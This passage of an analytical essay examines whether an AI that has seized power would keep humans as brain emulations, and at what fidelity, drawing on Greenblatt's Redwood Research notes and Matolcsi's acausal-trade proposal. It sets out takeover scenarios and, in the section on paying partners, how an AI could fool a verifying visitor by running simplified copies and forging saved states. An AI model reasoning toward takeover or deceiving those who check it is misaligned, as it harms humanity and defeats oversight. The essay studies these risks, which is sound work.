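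Someone else in the discussion counted matter instead of time. If a kilogram of ideal computer could do 10³⁵ operations a second, and a comfortable human life takes up a hundred times the person's own weight, that matter could instead do about 10³⁹ operations a second, enough to run about 2 × 10²¹ event-driven emulations. This doesn't settle the case for uploading, because all eight billion people would tie up only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass, a negligible loss to an AI that cared enough to accept a month's delay.

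On present hardware, human bodies use 280,000 times less power than event-driven emulations. Emulations would need much better chips or much simpler models to use less power than bodies. An AI might still prefer emulations because they are easier to store, move and protect, or because it wanted to use the whole Earth for something else.

### How little a saving frees

Suppose brute-force emulation of everyone takes a fraction f of the AI's budget, and a better method divides this by k. The saving is

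f − f/k

which is always less than f. If f is a trillionth, a thousandfold improvement frees 0.999 trillionths of the budget, and no improvement can free more than one trillionth.

Let c be the one-off cost of collecting and scanning people, and w the largest share the AI would give up to keep them. With the better method it keeps them if

w ≥ c + f/k

The saving changes the AI's decision only if w is at least c + f/k but less than c + f. With c at 10⁻¹² and f at 10⁻²⁹, these limits differ by about one part in 10¹⁷, so almost no plausible AI would have a w between them. The saving is also unlikely to change the decision of an AI that chooses like the fruit buyer, because keeping people would take almost as many resources even if emulation took none.

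The resources needed to run the minds matter more if the AI has already scanned everyone for some other reason, such as research. Then c has already been spent, and the AI only has to choose between running the scans and storing them. One commenter observes that paused uploads use fewer resources than running ones, and that someone who is never restarted is effectively dead. Greenblatt agrees that this amounts to death but expects an AI with any motive at all to run its uploads, because doing so would take so few resources. By the figures above, brute force would take more resources than the AI thought worthwhile only if it valued everyone's continued life at less than 10⁻²⁹ of its resources.

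### When the saving would matter

These fractions assume an AI that already has a large part of the universe or can wait for it. Soon after a takeover, it would have far less. An AI with a hundred million H100s could run 100 people by brute force, 2,500 with event-driven emulation, or a hundred million as distilled students. In those first years, who got to live could depend on how efficiently the AI ran them.

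The AI could also preserve people and run them later. Storing everyone's synapses would cost about $10 quadrillion a year at the cloud price given earlier, so the AI would probably have to preserve the brains themselves and scan them once it had more computers. If the preservation was good enough, the early shortage of computers would only delay people's lives.

Competition between AIs is more dangerous because it could make a shortage last much longer. In his notes, Greenblatt describes several AIs in an industrial race that fail to coordinate, where sparing people would take up a substantial share of any one AI's resources. A saving that looks trivial compared with the resources of the whole universe might then determine whether an AI that kept people fell behind its rivals. But if sparing people set an AI back mainly through the delay at the start, more efficient emulation wouldn't help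 much here either.

An impatient AI has a similar problem. If it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.8% of everything it wants by waiting a month, and about 0.05% by waiting two days. Even the two-day loss is hundreds of millions of times larger than a trillionth. Emulation that needs less computing would help in the early years, when computing is scarce and the AI values it most, but it would not make scanning faster.

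An AI that barely cares about people might also never get round to emulating them. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely, noting that human organisations are bad at pursuing small goals that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Optimization could make neglect slightly more likely, because somebody has to develop and test the simpler models. For an AI with energy to spare and little interest in people, simulating every neuron might take the least attention.

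An AI would have the strongest incentive to optimize if it wanted to run as many minds as possible. With the Sun's whole output and the same chips, it could run about 5 × 10¹⁷ people by brute force, 10¹⁹ by event-driven emulation, or 5 × 10²³ as distilled students. However much computing power it had, halving the amount each mind needs would double the number of minds. One commenter mentions that the computation required would also rise steeply if the AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as people. An AI that wanted to protect every animal might therefore have a reason to use less computation for each one.

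### The cheapest thing that passes

A low cost makes it easier for an AI to keep people, but it doesn't ensure that the AI keeps them intact. An AI that puts no value on what a simplification removes will simplify even if the saving is minute, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's AI leaves no gap for the sunlight. Suppose it has its own measure of what counts as a human, M, and wants some number of things that score above a threshold θ. It then looks for the model m that

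minimises cost(m), subject to M(m) ≥ θ

How cheap a version the AI would run depends on what M requires. If M requires the causal workings of a particular brain, the cheapest model that passes may be an event-driven emulation. If M requires only human-sounding conversation, a language model passes at about a millionth of the cost of brute-force simulation. If M requires only approval, a looped recording would pass.

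One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thinks that if some goals about people survived in an AI that took over, then 99% of the time, a number the commenter admits is made up, "low fidelity humans are simulated" and praise the AI around the clock. This is a plausible result of training that rewards an AI when people approve of its work, because the AI could get approval from the simulations without spending resources on the people who used to give it. Another commenter compares such substitutes to a plush toy, which can satisfy a wish for a pet.

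But the toy satisfies only some wishes. Someone whose dog has gone missing wants that dog back, and wouldn't accept a simpler animal that barked the same way. Greenblatt hopes an AI would care about people in this way, respecting what existing people want for themselves. He also thinks an AI would probably decide, on reflection, that it had no special interest in the exact state of the people now alive. He therefore gives only about an 8% chance that an active wish to kill or remake people would cause many deaths. That seems a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI would go out of its way to rewire everyone. It is less reassuring about simplification, because an AI that was indifferent to the difference could run people on a model that needs less computing power, even if it had no wish to degrade them.

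*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight care it had for humans. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might similarly edit them to suit its taste. In one of the page's examples, an AI saves matter by digitizing everyone and leaving them alone in a simulated world, where the first person to master the software becomes a permanent dictator. Detailed emulation could preserve those people perfectly without giving them lives worth having.

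### What a paying partner would accept

If the AI keeps people because someone pays it to, the buyer's standard matters as well as the AI's. The buyer might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets in space, or one that it never contacts. Greenblatt calls the second case acausal trade, where each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

Matolcsi sets out unusually specific terms. Suppose humanity, in some other version of history, builds an AI that shares its values and comes to control much of the universe. It then runs many simulations of worlds like ours, in which an AI that doesn't share human values takes over. An AI that has just taken power can't tell whether it is in one of them. If it leaves people alone, the simulators give it ten real planets, with a deduction for anyone it killed. If it destroys everyone's body but runs their uploads, it gets two planets, and only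 if the simulators' own superintelligent advisers confirm that the uploads have experiences like those of living people.

On these terms, an AI that uploaded everyone would forfeit at least eight planets to save one, so an AI that believed the offer would keep the bodies. If it had already destroyed them, the energy needed to run the emulations could matter. Suppose a planet is worth the sunlight that falls on it. On H100s, brute-force emulation of everyone would use about 32 planets' worth of sunlight, and event-driven emulation about 1.3, so a payment of two planets would cover only the event-driven version. Optimization could change the outcome in this case, but only because the example assumes inefficient hardware and a round number for the payment. Chips a hundred times more efficient would bring brute force down to a third of a planet, and Matolcsi also proposes raising the payment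 if the AI turns out to give up more than expected.

Other buyers might want something different. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagines some who prefer an untouched scan to people who have spent millions of years changing in poor conditions, and others who are curious and want a zoo. Since an AI wouldn't know in advance which buyers it might meet, the commenter thinks uploads would leave it with the most potential buyers. The same reasoning favours keeping the original scans in full detail, because an AI can make a cheaper version from a detailed scan later but can't recover the detail from a cheaper version. That reasoning doesn't give the AI a reason to run anyone in the meantime.

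Matolcsi's simulators can easily check on the AI because they own the computer it runs on. They watch what it does, and their advisers examine whether it has committed itself and its successors to never harming people. The AI must make this commitment before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators could inspect its emulations in the same way, variable by variable.

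A visitor from another star would find it much harder to check which version the AI had run. The AI could run simplified copies for a million years and load the detailed originals when the visitor arrived, though the originals would remember nothing of those years. The visitor could ask for saved states from random moments, run a detailed model forward from each, and see whether the person's recorded behaviour stayed within the range that the brain's noise allows. But an AI that can emulate people can probably also forge these records, so the visitor would need to examine the AI's design and hardware. The visitor might also refuse to pay for past lives at all, and offer only to take the scans and run them itself.

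In acausal trade, the buyer can check the AI's behaviour only by predicting it. A buyer that could predict whether the AI would spare people might also be able to predict which model it would run them on. The AI has to guess what the buyer would accept, which Matolcsi considers an ordinary prediction problem, much like working out which answers people would reward during training. An AI that wanted what the buyer offered but was unsure of the buyer's standard would do best to stay well above it.

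### Full detail as the safe choice

The smallness of the running cost also gives an AI that cares about particular people a reason not to optimize. Suppose a cheaper model saves an amount s per person, and there is a probability p that it loses something the AI values at v. The switch is worthwhile only if

p < s / v

One of Greenblatt's critics imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from a star it can use as it likes. Suppose it also loses one unit for each emulated person lost. Brute-force emulation of one person takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of a star's output, so even a method that used none of that output would save only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ units. The AI should switch only if the chance that the more efficient version fails to count as the same person is below two in a quadrillion. No test of behaviour could come close to establishing that,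 and given the disagreements about identity and consciousness, it is hard to see what else could.

A superintelligence might settle some of those questions. It would also have no reason to avoid exact shortcuts such as event-driven updates, so the argument counts only against pruning, simpler neurons and distillation.

The same reasoning favours more detail than the baseline model has. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, running all eight billion people on H100s at level 6, which adds the cell's chemistry, would take about 0.2% of the Sun's output, counting only the arithmetic. For the AI in this example, the extra detail would be worth the energy if the chance that a person's survival depended on it were more than about three in ten billion.
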